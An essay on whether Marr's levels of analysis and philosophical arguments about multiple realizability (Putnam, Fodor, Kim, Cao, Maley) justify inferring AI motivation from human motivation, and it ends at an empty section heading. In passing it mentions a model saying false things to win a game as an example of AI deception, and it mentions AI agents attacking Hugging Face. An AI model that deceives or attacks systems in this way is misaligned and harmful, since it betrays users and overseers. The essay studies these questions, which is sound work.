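# Marr's levels and inferences from human motivation to AI motivation

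## The objection, the reply and Marr's three levels

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence whose goals fit what people intend. Any goals a modern AI system has come from its training, rather than from engineers writing them in line by line. People also learn to want much of what they want, and they have been available to study for much longer. Some alignment researchers therefore study how a person comes to want money or care about a friend, hoping to learn how an AI system will come to want things.

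Critics answer that brains and artificial networks differ too much for the lesson to carry over. One reply draws on David Marr, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on vision in the 1970s. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. According to this reply, if a brain and a network share a problem and a procedure, the difference in parts does not matter, and evidence about human motivation is evidence about AI motivation. Motivation here means whatever makes a system pursue some outcomes rather than others, in both new and familiar situations.

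### Marr's cash register

Marr explained his levels, in a 1982 book on vision, with the cash register at a supermarket checkout.

The computational level describes what problem the register solves and why that is the right problem. The register adds, so given 3 and 4 it returns 7. Marr explained why it adds rather than multiplies by appealing to rules that shoppers already have about what a fair bill looks like. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Someone who buys an item and then returns it should end up having spent nothing. Marr held that these rules together define addition, although strictly, a register that started again from zero whenever its total reached 100 would also satisfy them. Later writers often reduce this level to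 a mapping from inputs to outputs, but Marr gave equal weight to why that mapping is the right one.

The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and which steps it takes. It might use decimal, binary or Roman numerals. With decimal numerals, it can add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as the gears of an old register or the transistors of a new one. A child adding on paper may follow the same steps as both registers. Marr's other example was a machine that two engineers had built from a wooden construction set. It played tic-tac-toe by the standard unbeatable method.

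Each description determines some things and leaves others open. Specifying the problem as addition determines the correct total for every basket, but not the notation or the steps used to calculate it. Specifying decimal digits and carrying determines the order of the steps and the typical mistakes, such as a total that is off by ten or a hundred because of a forgotten carry, but not the physical material.

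Marr called the levels loosely coupled, but he thought the hardware also affects which algorithm is used. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, counted four levels instead of three and already had the choice of algorithm depend on more than the problem. In the 1982 book he gave a reason. Connections in a brain outnumber nerve cells by roughly ten thousand to one, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, so methods that do many things at once suit the brain and step-by-step methods suit the computer.

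Marr's own research had also taught him that a good account of the problem is not enough to identify the algorithm. With Tomaso Poggio he devised a procedure for stereo vision, which recovers depth by matching the left eye's image to the right eye's. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not work that way, and three years later they published a second procedure that fitted the evidence better. Their account of the problem stayed the same. Marr remarked that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits, which matters for predicting a machine's behaviour in unusual circumstances.

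### Applying the levels to a network, twice

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of weights. Software tunes them automatically on large datasets, according to the overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which nonetheless organises the subject by Marr's levels.

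The training objective is the quantity that this software adjusts the weights to improve. For a language model, it is at first success at predicting the next word or piece of a word. In some training, the network acts and a rule called the reward function scores the outcomes. Generalization is how the trained system behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* describes a failure of generalization in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a chihuahua, then labels it a microwave after someone adds carefully chosen noise that no human viewer would notice.

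Hamrick and Mohamed's *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) applies the three levels to the Deep Q-Network, a program that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, the program's goal is to choose the actions that bring the highest score. At the algorithmic level, it uses Q-learning, which estimates the future reward each action will bring and corrects the estimate step by step. Other learning methods would serve the same goal. The implementational level covers the network's design and the remaining software choices.

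All of that describes how the program learns. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, pointed out that such an analysis does not explain what the finished network represents or what steps it goes through when it plays. One can know that Q-learning produced a network without knowing how the network determines where to move the paddle. Marr's levels therefore apply separately to the learning process, which changes the network, and to the trained system.

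| Level | The learning process | The trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Find the actions that earn the highest score | Turn the current screen into a move |
| Algorithmic | Q-learning | The representations and steps that training happened to produce, which researchers have to discover |
| Implementational | The training software and the chips that run it | The units and weights, and the chips that run them |

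A person divides in the same way, into the learning that goes on over a lifetime and the brain as it is today.

Writers do not always keep the columns separate, sometimes for good reason. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, treat the training objective as the computational level of the language model itself. They do so because people wrote the objective, which makes it one of the few things about such a model that anyone understands well. This also lets them predict that a system shaped by predicting text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness is irrelevant. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. It decoded simple ciphers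 with 51% accuracy when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. So a training objective can affect behaviour well outside the training task. But such an effect does not amount to a goal, and the results can be explained without supposing that GPT-4 wants to predict text.

### The disanalogy objection

The disanalogy objection is the claim that brains and networks differ too much for human evidence to tell us about AI motivation. Its supporters point out that evolution gave people hunger, pain and parental instincts before they learned anything, while no AI system has been through the selection pressures that made empathy advantageous. Some critics conclude that any alignment plan resting on empathy is naive. People also grow up among others of roughly equal strength. They treat animals, which are weaker, much worse than they treat each other,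 and a person who had always been able to crush every opponent might not have become considerate. A powerful AI system could be in that person's position. Brains and networks are also built differently, starting with their wiring. On this view, an account of how children become kind applies only to children, and extending it to machines is a guess.

### The computational-level reply

According to the computational-level reply, the hardware differs, but the difference does not block the inference. There is no canonical statement of the whole reply, so the following version is a reconstruction, with a name for each premise.

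1. Same-problem premise: the brain and the network solve the same problem.
2. Same-algorithm premise: systems that solve the same problem do so by the same algorithm.
3. Hardware-independence premise: the algorithm, and not what runs it, fixes what a system is motivated to do.
4. Conclusion: findings about human motivation carry over to the network.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so the dispute is about the premises. Parts of these premises appear in separate sources, usually stated more carefully. *What is the Relationship Between Biological Brains & AI?*, a set of slides by the MIT neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher for the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, goes through Marr's levels one at a time. Kanwisher says the problem is "by definition" the same for brains and AI systems that solve the same problems. This is true but gives the reply very little support, because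 it leaves open whether a given brain and a given network solve the same problem. For example, a child learning to share toys may or may not be solving the same problem as a chatbot learning to please the people who rate its answers.

Kanwisher treats whether the algorithms are the same as an open empirical question. She lists encouraging results on object recognition, on hearing speech and music, and on language, but none on motivation. She also asks whether the obvious difference in hardware matters, and quotes Marr's view that the computations underlying perception depend more on the problem being solved than on the hardware. She allows that hardware may matter wherever the representations turn out to differ. The reply's premises include answers to these questions, which Kanwisher leaves open.

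The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope use a comparison with flight to answer the objection that AI systems will not share our evolutionary history. By the same reasoning, they argue, aeroplanes could not fly, because they did not evolve to do so. The Wright brothers did not have to repeat the evolution of birds. A machine can also do more than the animal that first used the same principle. No bird can lift a ton, but aeroplanes use the same aerodynamics to lift far more. Turner and Pope conclude that people should work out the mechanism by which humans come to care about one another, for which they propose a theory, before deciding that it cannot work in a machine.

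The comparison between aeroplanes and birds answers the blanket objection well, but it gives the reply less support than it seems to. Aeroplanes and birds face the same problem and the same physical constraints, but they use different methods. Someone who had watched birds and predicted that aircraft would flap would have been wrong. Ku and colleagues use bird flight to make the same point about the algorithmic level, where different species flap and soar in different ways to solve one problem. The comparison is a reason to look for principles, but it doesn't support the same-algorithm premise.

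A piece in The Transmitter argues for making AI safer by imitating the human behaviours and computations useful for safety, without trying to "import brains wholesale". An engineer who does this makes the AI's algorithms similar to human ones on purpose. Defending the reply requires showing that the algorithms will be similar even in systems that companies build for other reasons.

Linguists and psychologists are having much the same argument about language. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend the use of language models to study human language and answer 25 sets of commentators. Among these, Resnik, and Nair and Phillips, object that a match at the computational level is not enough by itself to support conclusions about the levels below. Resnik imagines aliens who learned to produce language by reading every text ever written, and sees no reason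 why the mechanisms in their heads should correspond to ours. Sharks and dolphins both find prey, for example, but he notes that sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald expect more convergence than that, because research has found linguistic structure inside language models and parallels between artificial networks and the visual system. They concede that convergence may be possible without having happened. Their best answer to the shark example is that dolphin scientists would still learn a great deal from a shark, including what catching prey does not require. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying that one animal's mechanism can be inferred from the other's.

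A theory may fit behaviour neatly without describing the mechanism that produces it, though the fit makes it tempting to assume that it does. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives the example of people who reason in line with logic or with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. They may not have anything like the formula running in their heads.

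The reply also depends on which column of the table above its premises describe. If they are about learning processes, a brain and a network may learn from reward by the same algorithm and still want quite different things, as two people with similar brains but different childhoods do. Inferring a shared motivation then requires the further premise that their rewards and experiences were similar. If the premises are about trained systems, the conclusion follows without that addition, but it is much harder to establish that an adult brain and a trained network run the same algorithm. The reply sounds most persuasive when the evidence comes from the learning process and the conclusion is about the trained system.

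### Three things "motivation" may mean

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses deception by an AI system to show how one word can cover several research questions. At the computational level, a researcher would ask what function the deception serves and what counts as success; at the algorithmic level, how the system represents the truth and the intention to hide it; and at the implementational level, which circuits carry out the deception. Finding that a model says false things to win a game answers only some of these questions.

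"Motivation" also has several meanings. It may mean a pattern of behaviour in which the system keeps bringing about a certain outcome and finds another route when something blocks the usual one. It may mean an internal representation of the outcome that guides action, so that altering the representation would alter what the system does. Or it may mean the reward the system was trained on. People have this last meaning in mind when they say that a game-playing program "wants points", although the points may have affected the program only during training.

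Knowing what rewards a person or a machine does not by itself tell us which thoughts or representations guide its behavior. A man on a diet finds sweet taste rewarding but leaves the cake alone because he is thinking about his health. Hamrick and Mohamed discuss the complaint that the Atari program never really knew what a ball or a paddle was. Its reward was for points and did not require it to represent objects, so a high score tells us little about what it represented.

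GPT-4 provides an example closer to human attitudes. When researchers asked it directly whether women are poor at management, it gave a cautious answer and advised against stereotypes. When they asked it to choose between the names "Julia" and "Ben" for each word in a list, it often gave home, parent and wedding to Julia and office, management and salary to Ben. Ku and colleagues take the second result as a sign of associations that direct questions do not reveal. Both results are still behaviour, so the internal association is an inference.

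The distinction affects what the reply can establish. Claims that a network and a human being have "the same motivation" often start from the reward, which engineers know because they wrote it or at least built the system that produces it. But people worry about how AI will behave in situations its training never covered. The reward function alone does not determine that behaviour, since many internal arrangements can earn the same reward in training and lead to different behaviour afterwards. The hardware-independence premise is most plausible when motivation means the internal representation, because a representation and the steps that use it are part of the algorithm.

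### Are the levels any use?

Jonathan Pillow argued against Marr's framework in a published debate among neuroscientists (*Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, 2024). He had taught the three levels for years before he turned against them, and he still thinks they have some value, so he objects mainly to their dominance.

Pillow first objects that Marr favoured the computational level without sufficient justification. Starting from the problem has worked for simple tasks, such as locating a sound from the delay between the two ears, but it has done badly on harder ones. Marr's own programme for vision led to dead ends, and the systems that now recognise objects came from learning algorithms applied to large datasets. Pillow also objects that the levels do not separate in a brain as they do in a digital computer. He cites the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who observed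 that Marr must be wrong if, as connectionists believe, "the connection is the computation". Finally, Pillow finds the number three arbitrary. A recurrent neural network, a common model in neuroscience, could be placed at any of the levels, and Poggio eventually proposed seven levels.

The point about separation weakens the reply most. Ku and colleagues, who favour the levels, agree that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and they put weights on the implementational side. If weights are hardware, the hardware-independence premise is false, since changing a network's weights can change everything it does. The premise could be true only if the weights are part of the algorithm, or are what encodes it, and "hardware" means just chips and cells. The premise is then believable for an artificial network, which one can move from one chip to another with its behaviour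 more or less intact. It is harder to assess for a brain, because nobody has transferred one to different hardware.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which is about assessing consciousness in AI, makes a related objection, that Marr's implementational level lumps together a system's internal causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's interactions with its environment. A chip differs from a nerve cell in internal causal structure, but an animal that must eat to stay alive differs from a chatbot in the other two, which seem much more relevant to what it wants. One could even argue that the need to eat is part of the problem the animal solves, in which case the disagreement is about the premise that both systems solve the same problem.

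Love (2015) has a different worry. In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, he argues that theories that begin with the problem are under-constrained. When such a theory fails to match what people do, theorists can revise its assumptions about the goal or the environment until it fits, so no result could overturn the assumption that people are rational. The same-problem premise is open to the same objection, because with enough freedom in describing the problem, one can describe a brain and almost any network as solving the same one.

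Love recommends starting from the algorithmic level and working outward. A theory at that level specifies particular representations and steps, which researchers can check against people's errors, response times and brain recordings. In one study he describes, volunteers learned to sort items by a rule that had exceptions. Researchers fitted a model of category learning to the volunteers' choices and calculated, for each trial, how strongly the model recognised the item and how much it corrected itself after feedback. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, tracked both quantities as predicted. The evidence is correlational, but it bears on a specific algorithm, which a match in overall performance cannot do. Defending the reply on Love's terms would require naming an algorithm for some human motivation, testing it in people, and then looking for it in the network.

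Love doubts that Marr's divisions are necessary but still uses the levels as labels for different kinds of theory. Pillow thinks that sorting research by level is often unproductive, even when the levels serve only as labels. The reply relies on the levels for more than labelling, because its argument moves from one level to the next and succeeds only if each step is valid.

### Which premise each case tests

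Humans and octopuses appear to share hunger despite having very different nervous systems, which tests the hardware-independence premise. Philosophers discuss such examples as cases of multiple realizability, the thesis that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems. Salt-deprived rats and patients with Parkinson's disease challenge the same premise, since the state of a body or the chemistry of a brain may change what an animal or a person wants. Networks that pass on preferences through number sequences also challenge it, because details below the algorithmic level may matter.

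Networks that solve the same problem in different ways provide a direct test of the same-algorithm premise. Researchers have disagreed about how different those ways are, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that mix levels of abstraction. Dopamine provides a test for learning processes, because researchers have linked this chemical messenger in the brain to a reward-learning algorithm also used in machines. Networks with identical training scores but different goals provide a test for trained systems.

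The same-problem premise matters when drawing inferences from how children come to care about other people, because a child and a network in training may not face the same task. It also matters in the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators had to work out what problem the agents were solving before they could say why the agents attacked.

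## Hunger in humans and octopuses

Philosophers defended something like the hardware-independence premise before Marr wrote about his levels, and one of their examples was hunger. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) argued against the mind-brain identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of physical and chemical state of the brain, just as water is H2O. A person and an octopus can both be hungry. Putnam argued that if their brains are in different physical states when they are hungry, hunger is not a kind of brain state.

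### Putnam's argument in steps

Putnam treated the identity theory as a scientific hypothesis and asked what its defenders would have to find, rather than trying to refute it by reflecting on what words mean. Some philosophers had argued that pain cannot be a brain state, because a person can know she is in pain and know nothing about her brain. Putnam answered that people can likewise know a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, and temperature is still the average energy of moving molecules.

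For pain, they would need a physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs would all have to be capable of it. So, by a law of nature, would the brain of any extraterrestrial that can feel pain. The theory also covers every psychological state, so a single exception would refute it. Putnam suggested hunger:

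1. If the identity theory is true, hunger is one kind of physical-chemical brain state, and all hungry animals share it.
2. Mammals and octopuses can both be hungry.
3. The physical-chemical state that goes with hunger in a mammal differs from the one that goes with hunger in an octopus.
4. Therefore hunger is not one kind of brain state, and the identity theory is false.

The conclusion follows, but the third step is a claim about animals, and Putnam had no measurements to support it. He thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some state would fit the pattern, but he also mentioned evidence against this. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, into what he called virtually identical structures, so evolution might also have produced a single physical basis for a mental state. He considered that possible but ambitious, especially as a claim about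 every mental state in every creature.

If Putnam was right, hunger is multiply realizable. Philosophers call the different physical states that can underlie it its realizers.

### What the two animals share

Putnam proposed that pain and hunger are functional states of the whole organism, meaning that they are defined by their causes and effects. He described an organism with a machine table, which lists the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. In an invented fragment of such a table, an animal in state A approaches food it sees nine times in ten, and a full meal usually puts it into state B. In state B, it approaches food it sees one time in ten, and several hours without food put it back into state A. State A is a crude sketch of hunger. The table does not specify any nerve cells, so a person and an octopus could both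 satisfy it.

A machine table is closest to Marr's algorithmic level, since it specifies internal states and the steps between them. If a motive is a state in such a table, the hardware-independence premise is true almost by definition, because two systems with the same table have the same motives whatever they are made of. But Putnam assumed that the description also specifies the physical sense organs and organs of movement. A hungry animal receives signals from its gut and blood, so a program without such inputs would not satisfy the animal's table.

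Putnam also admitted that everything satisfies some machine table. So for a brain and a network to share a mental state, they must satisfy the same table, and it must be rich enough for that state. For pain, he wanted something like a ranking of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage. The creature would rank those signals very low among its preferences. His account of pain therefore assumes a creature that wants some things more than others.

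People decide that an animal is hungry by watching what it does. Putnam called it a truism that similar behaviour is some reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. He added that the likeness between species is "an artifact of the way in which we identify these states". People call an animal thirsty only if it tends to seek drink and stops once it has had enough, so all thirsty animals are alike in that respect. Similarly, if people say that a program wants points because it keeps collecting them, the program may resemble a person who wants money only in that both keep collecting something.

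### Fodor's extension to the special sciences

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science other than basic physics. He was arguing against reductionism, the view that each law of a special science, such as economics or psychology, corresponds to a law of physics. Suppose psychologists establish that hunger (S1) brings about searching for food (S2). To reduce this law to physics, someone would have to find physical kinds P1 and P2 such that

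S1 ↔ P1, S2 ↔ P2, and P1 → P2.

The formulas with double arrows are bridge laws, which connect the vocabulary of psychology with that of physics. The formula with the single arrow is a law of physics.

Fodor's main example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. When two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend the poorer coin and hoard the better one. Economists can state this law for monetary exchanges in general, whether they involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signing a cheque. Fodor wrote that it would be an accident "on a cosmic scale" if a single physical kind covered all these exchanges, though he accepted that each one is a physical event. He expected psychological kinds to be like monetary ones, partly because it seemed increasingly likely that machines with no neurons could fit psychological descriptions.

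A reductionist can still say that hunger is P1 or P2 or P3, and so on. Putnam had dismissed such lists without giving a reason. Fodor argued against them on the grounds that laws connect genuine kinds, and that joining unrelated kinds with "or" does not make a new kind. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction produces heat, but Fodor did not think it a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat.

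Fodor's explanation of why psychological laws have exceptions is the part of his paper that matters most for inferences about AI. A psychological law holds in each physical system through that system's own mechanism. Hunger leads to searching in mammals through one set of physical connections and in octopuses through another. If some other system has a state that counts as hunger, but no law of physics connects that state to searching, the system is an exception to the psychological law. The exception does not refute the law, which was never supposed to hold everywhere. So although Fodor wanted to defend psychology's independence from physics, his account does not guarantee that a law found in people will hold in the next kind of system that fits the description, and somebody still has to examine that system's mechanism or behaviour.

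### Kim on jade

*Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) accepts multiple realizability for the sake of argument but argues, against Fodor, that evidence about one realization of a kind may not support generalizations about the whole kind. Jade, for example, consists of two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. If people examined millions of pieces of jade, found every one green, and then discovered that all the pieces were jadeite, they would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite. They should therefore not be confident that the next piece of jade will be green.

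Philosophers call a generalization projectible when observed cases give a reason to expect the same of new ones. "Jade is green" is not projectible. If generalizations like it were, claims would be far too easy to confirm. Observing black ravens would support the claim that everything that is either a raven or a swan is black, which implies that swans are black.

Kim thought that mental states might be in the same position as jade. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. Kim argued that we shouldn't expect the same of Martians whose psychology runs on a very different physical mechanism, since the law holds for humans because of how their brains are wired. He also used Fodor's argument about lists against him. If pain amounts to a list of unlike physical states, and no law can be about such a list, then no law can be about pain in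 general. Psychology would divide into separate theories for humans, reptiles and Martians, and scientists could explain each theory through the physiology of the creatures it covers.

An alignment researcher who studies how people come to want money in order to predict how an AI might is in much the same position as a geologist who studies only jadeite in order to predict the properties of nephrite. All the observations come from one realizer, and the inference is about another. This objection is harder to answer with the computational-level reply than the observation that brains and networks are different, because it applies even if both have the motive. What psychologists have learned about the motive in people still need not be true of it in the network.

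Kim's argument does not rule out every inference of this kind. He observed that one can also divide emeralds into African and non-African ones, and that green African emeralds are still good evidence that the others are green, because all emeralds are alike in the relevant ways. An inference from brains to networks therefore depends on whether the two are relevantly alike, as the two groups of emeralds are, or different, as the two minerals called jade are. Multiple realizability does not settle which.

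Fodor had in effect replied to Kim in advance. He argued that any two things, however different physically, have indefinitely many properties in common, and he saw no reason why some of those properties should not support laws. Temperature is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that temperature in a gas is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate about fixed positions, it is a somewhat different quantity, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Yet heat passes from a hotter body to a colder one whatever the two are made of, so physically different realizers can obey the same law. But physicists have tested this law in many materials and have a theory that explains why it holds in all of them, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of motivation.

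Other defenders of multiple realizability have pointed out that it may occur even within one species or one person. Brains reorganise after injury and as they learn, and the philosopher Terence Horgan suggested that "multiple realizability might well begin at home". If so, Kim's argument seems to imply that psychologists cannot generalise from one person to another, yet they do so successfully. Kim answered that people are probably alike enough physically for this to work, and that a single science of human psychology is possible only because of that fortunate fact. His answer is plausible for people, but it also means that the success of generalising from person to person does not support generalising from people to machines.

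Some functionalists define a mental state by its place in an entire psychological theory. Kim noted that on this definition humans and Martians share no mental state unless the whole theory, including the law about pain and anxiety, is true of both. One would then have to know that the law held for a machine before saying that the machine had the state, so one could not use the human case to infer that the law held for the machine.

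### Coarse and fine descriptions

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the puzzle about octopuses comes from describing minds less precisely than brains. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, summarises their argument, which concerns pain but applies equally to hunger. If people described brains as roughly as they talk about pain, human and octopus brains would have as much in common as human and octopus pains do. A finer description of the brains would reveal differences, but so would a finer description of what pain does in each animal. Either way, the mental state and the brain state match, so the example no longer counts against the identity theory.

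For example, whether humans and octopuses have the same kind of eye depends on how detailed the description is. Both have a lens that focuses light on a sheet of light-sensitive cells, but these cells face toward the incoming light in octopuses and away from it in humans.

Polger (2024) explains in *Multiple Realizability* that an experiment on ferrets raises the same difficulty. Researchers rerouted signals from the ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could still see. This looks like one ability with two realizers. Sceptics reply that the rewired ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, and that their hearing cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. They conclude that the ability was not quite the same and that the tissue was less different than it first seemed.

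Putnam's paper offers the start of a reply to Bechtel and Mundale. He took the identity theory to be about physical-chemical states, and said that if its defenders meant another kind of state, their hypothesis was empty until they specified which kind. A description of the brain broad enough to cover both people and octopuses might be that something in it detects low energy reserves and makes the animal seek food, which hardly differs from the functional description Putnam preferred.

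Whether or not the identity theory is right, how we describe a motive strongly affects what we can predict from it. Someone who knows only that octopuses get hungry can predict that they will look for food, but not whether they will eat more in company, as people do. Alignment researchers want more detailed predictions of this kind, such as whether a system that seems to care about its users will continue to do so when its circumstances change. A description loose enough to fit both people and networks may not be detailed enough to support such predictions.

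### Who has to show what

In the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization*, Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that defenders of multiple realizability have taken on a burden of proof that they rarely discharge. They have to explain how two things can be the same kind of thing and yet relevantly different. An hourglass is not a second way to realize a watch, because it isn't enough like a watch. Two watches that differ only in the length of the minute hand are not two realizations either, because the difference is too trivial. A digital watch and one with hands do qualify. Polger and Shapiro propose four conditions, which in the case of hunger would be roughly these:

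- Psychology classifies the human state and the octopus state together, as hunger.
- Some other science, such as neuroscience, classifies them separately.
- The features that separate them in neuroscience are among those that make each of them a case of hunger.
- The differences go beyond the ordinary variation between one case of hunger and another.

Octopus blood is blue, for instance, but that difference would count toward multiple realization only if the blueness helped make the animal hungry. Putnam's example may meet all four conditions, but showing this would take detailed knowledge of how hunger works in humans and octopuses, which his paper does not provide. Polger and Shapiro apply the conditions to evidence from brain plasticity, artificial intelligence and convergent evolution, and conclude that much of it does not meet them. They allow that some psychological states may well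 be multiply realized while others are identical to brain states.

Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett defend multiple realizability against such critics. They argue that two systems can have the same property because differences in one part make up for differences in another, an idea Aizawa later developed. For example, a copper wire can have the same resistance as a much shorter wire of nichrome, the alloy in toaster elements, because the extra length makes up for copper's being a better conductor. By this standard, multiple realization is common, and one person's hunger may well differ physically from another's and still be hunger.

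I find no reason to reject this standard as a definition.

But a similarity that depends on offsetting differences may hold only under certain conditions. Heating both wires by a hundred degrees raises the copper's resistance by about 40% but hardly changes the nichrome's. Similarly, a brain and a network might behave alike in every situation tested so far and then diverge in a new one.

### Brain cells with several jobs

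Cao thinks Putnam's bet on different physical realizers looks much worse now than it did in 1967. A part's job limits what it can be made of, and a part that does several jobs is harder to replace than a part that does one. The usual examples of multiple realizability, such as mousetraps, have a single purpose, but brain cells have several. ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, also carries signals between them. Blood vessels send signals to nerve fibres by releasing nitric oxide. Astrocytes, which biologists long regarded as mere support for neurons, directly control some behaviour in fruit flies. Cao argues that because evolution entangled the brain's metabolism with its signalling, few other materials could do everything that brain tissue does.

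The argument bears on a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn expected the person to keep talking just as before. Cao counts a cell's changes to itself among its outputs, since they affect its later responses, so a chip would have to reproduce those as well. Simulating the chemistry would also be hard, because simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation.

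Cao's doubts are about the whole collection of states and processes that make up a mind "in the wild". She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties of the brain matter there. She cites artificial networks that model particular perceptual abilities as relatively successful cases, and as evidence that a task can sharply limit which designs will work.

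Motivation, as the computational-level reply uses the word, is not narrow in this sense, because it has to explain behaviour in new situations as well as familiar ones. Hunger looks like an especially bad candidate for the exception, since the brain itself depends on the energy supply that hunger regulates. Some part of motivation, such as estimating how much reward an action will bring, might be narrow enough. The reply also requires only that a machine resemble people in whatever matters for a particular motive, not that it duplicate a whole brain, and Cao's argument allows for that. But defenders of the reply would then have to say which features of the brain matter for that motive.

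Cao quotes a review of Polger and Shapiro's book in which Mazviita Chirimuuta partly defends multiple realizability. Chirimuuta agrees that living, metabolizing cells are crucial to what the nervous system does, but thinks its functions can still be multiply realized. Living things keep working in much the same way while their material constantly changes, as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while air moves through it. Someone who studied only individual cells or small circuits could miss this pattern, so neuroscientists need descriptions at an intermediate scale. Cao agrees that such descriptions would be valuable but is less sure that multiply realizable ones exist. Even if they do, a pattern that persists when one living cell replaces another may not persist in silicon.

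### When the algorithm is the hardware

In *The physicality of representation*, Maley (2021) argues that in some systems the algorithm cannot be separated from the hardware. A digital thermometer represents a temperature with numerals, and the numerals "55" are no bigger than the numerals "54". In a mercury thermometer, the column gets taller as the temperature rises. Maley calls a representation analog when a physical quantity stands for another quantity by growing and shrinking with it. The physical quantity need not vary smoothly, so an hourglass that drops one grain of sand per second is still analog.

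Maley compares several machines that perform integration, which means adding up a changing quantity over time, such as finding the distance a car has travelled from a record of its speed. A digital computer follows a numerical recipe that approximates the total in small steps. One kind of analog computer feeds a voltage into an amplifier whose output loops back to its input, and the output voltage is the total. A mechanical integrator has a small wheel that rests on a turning disc. The farther the wheel is from the disc's centre, the faster it turns, and the total number of turns is the answer. Neither analog machine follows a recipe, and explaining how it gets the answer requires describing its voltages or wheels. Maley concludes that Marr's algorithmic and implementational levels are a single level in such machines. The amplifier and the wheel share only the computational level.

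Maley thinks analog computation is the best model of the brain, insofar as the brain computes, though he doesn't claim that every neural process fits it. Receptors in muscle fire faster when the muscle stretches more. Some animals locate a sound by the interval between the signals from their two ears. In both cases, a physical quantity in the nervous system directly represents a quantity outside it.

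If Maley is right, the reply has trouble with the same-algorithm premise as well as with hardware independence. A brain that computes with firing rates and a network that runs on digital chips would not share an algorithm even if they solved the same problem. For Maley, the fact that both integrators keep a running total does not show that they share a procedure, because "keeping a running total" describes what they compute, which belongs to the computational level.

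This is partly a disagreement about which of Marr's levels a description belongs to. Two systems that both track the time since the last meal share something that helps predict their behavior, whichever level it belongs to. But physical differences still matter at the extremes, as Marr said differences between algorithms do. For example, engineers sometimes had to scale down the numbers in electronic analog computers to avoid overloading the circuits, whereas a mechanical integrator has a wheel that can slip.

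Maley thinks some differences in material do not matter. A mechanical integrator can be made of steel, aluminium or even oak, as long as the mechanism works. He does not count these as different realizations of the computation, though Aizawa and Gillett would. So, on his view, a motive could survive a change of material, but his argument gives less support to the idea that it would survive a change of mechanism.

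### Possible and actual sameness

Polger calls a kind multiply realizable if it is "actually or possibly realized" by relevantly different physical things. People have memories because of the hippocampus, and bees have them because of structures called mushroom bodies, so memory is actually realized in different ways if human and bee memory are the same kind of thing. Polger treats memory in an implanted silicon chip as a future possibility.

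If hunger is identical to a certain brain state, as the identity theory claims, then on the usual understanding of identity, hunger could not occur without that state. The theory would therefore be false if a creature could be hungry without that state, even if no such creature ever existed.

The computational-level reply concludes that findings about human motivation carry over to a particular network. To support this, it must show that the network has the same motive as humans, not just that the motive could exist in different hardware. The network might instead have a different motive that produces similar behaviour in training, or nothing that deserves to be called a motive.

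We can predict that an octopus will look for food without a theory of multiple realizability, because it has to eat to stay alive, it hunts, and it comes from a long line of animals that did the same. A network has no such history, so the evidence has to come from the network itself. Polger and Shapiro point out that psychologists regularly show that intervening on a psychological process changes what an organism does. Researchers could try this with a network by altering an internal state that they believe corresponds to a human motive and checking whether the network's choices change as a person's would.

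## Networks that solve the same problem in different ways

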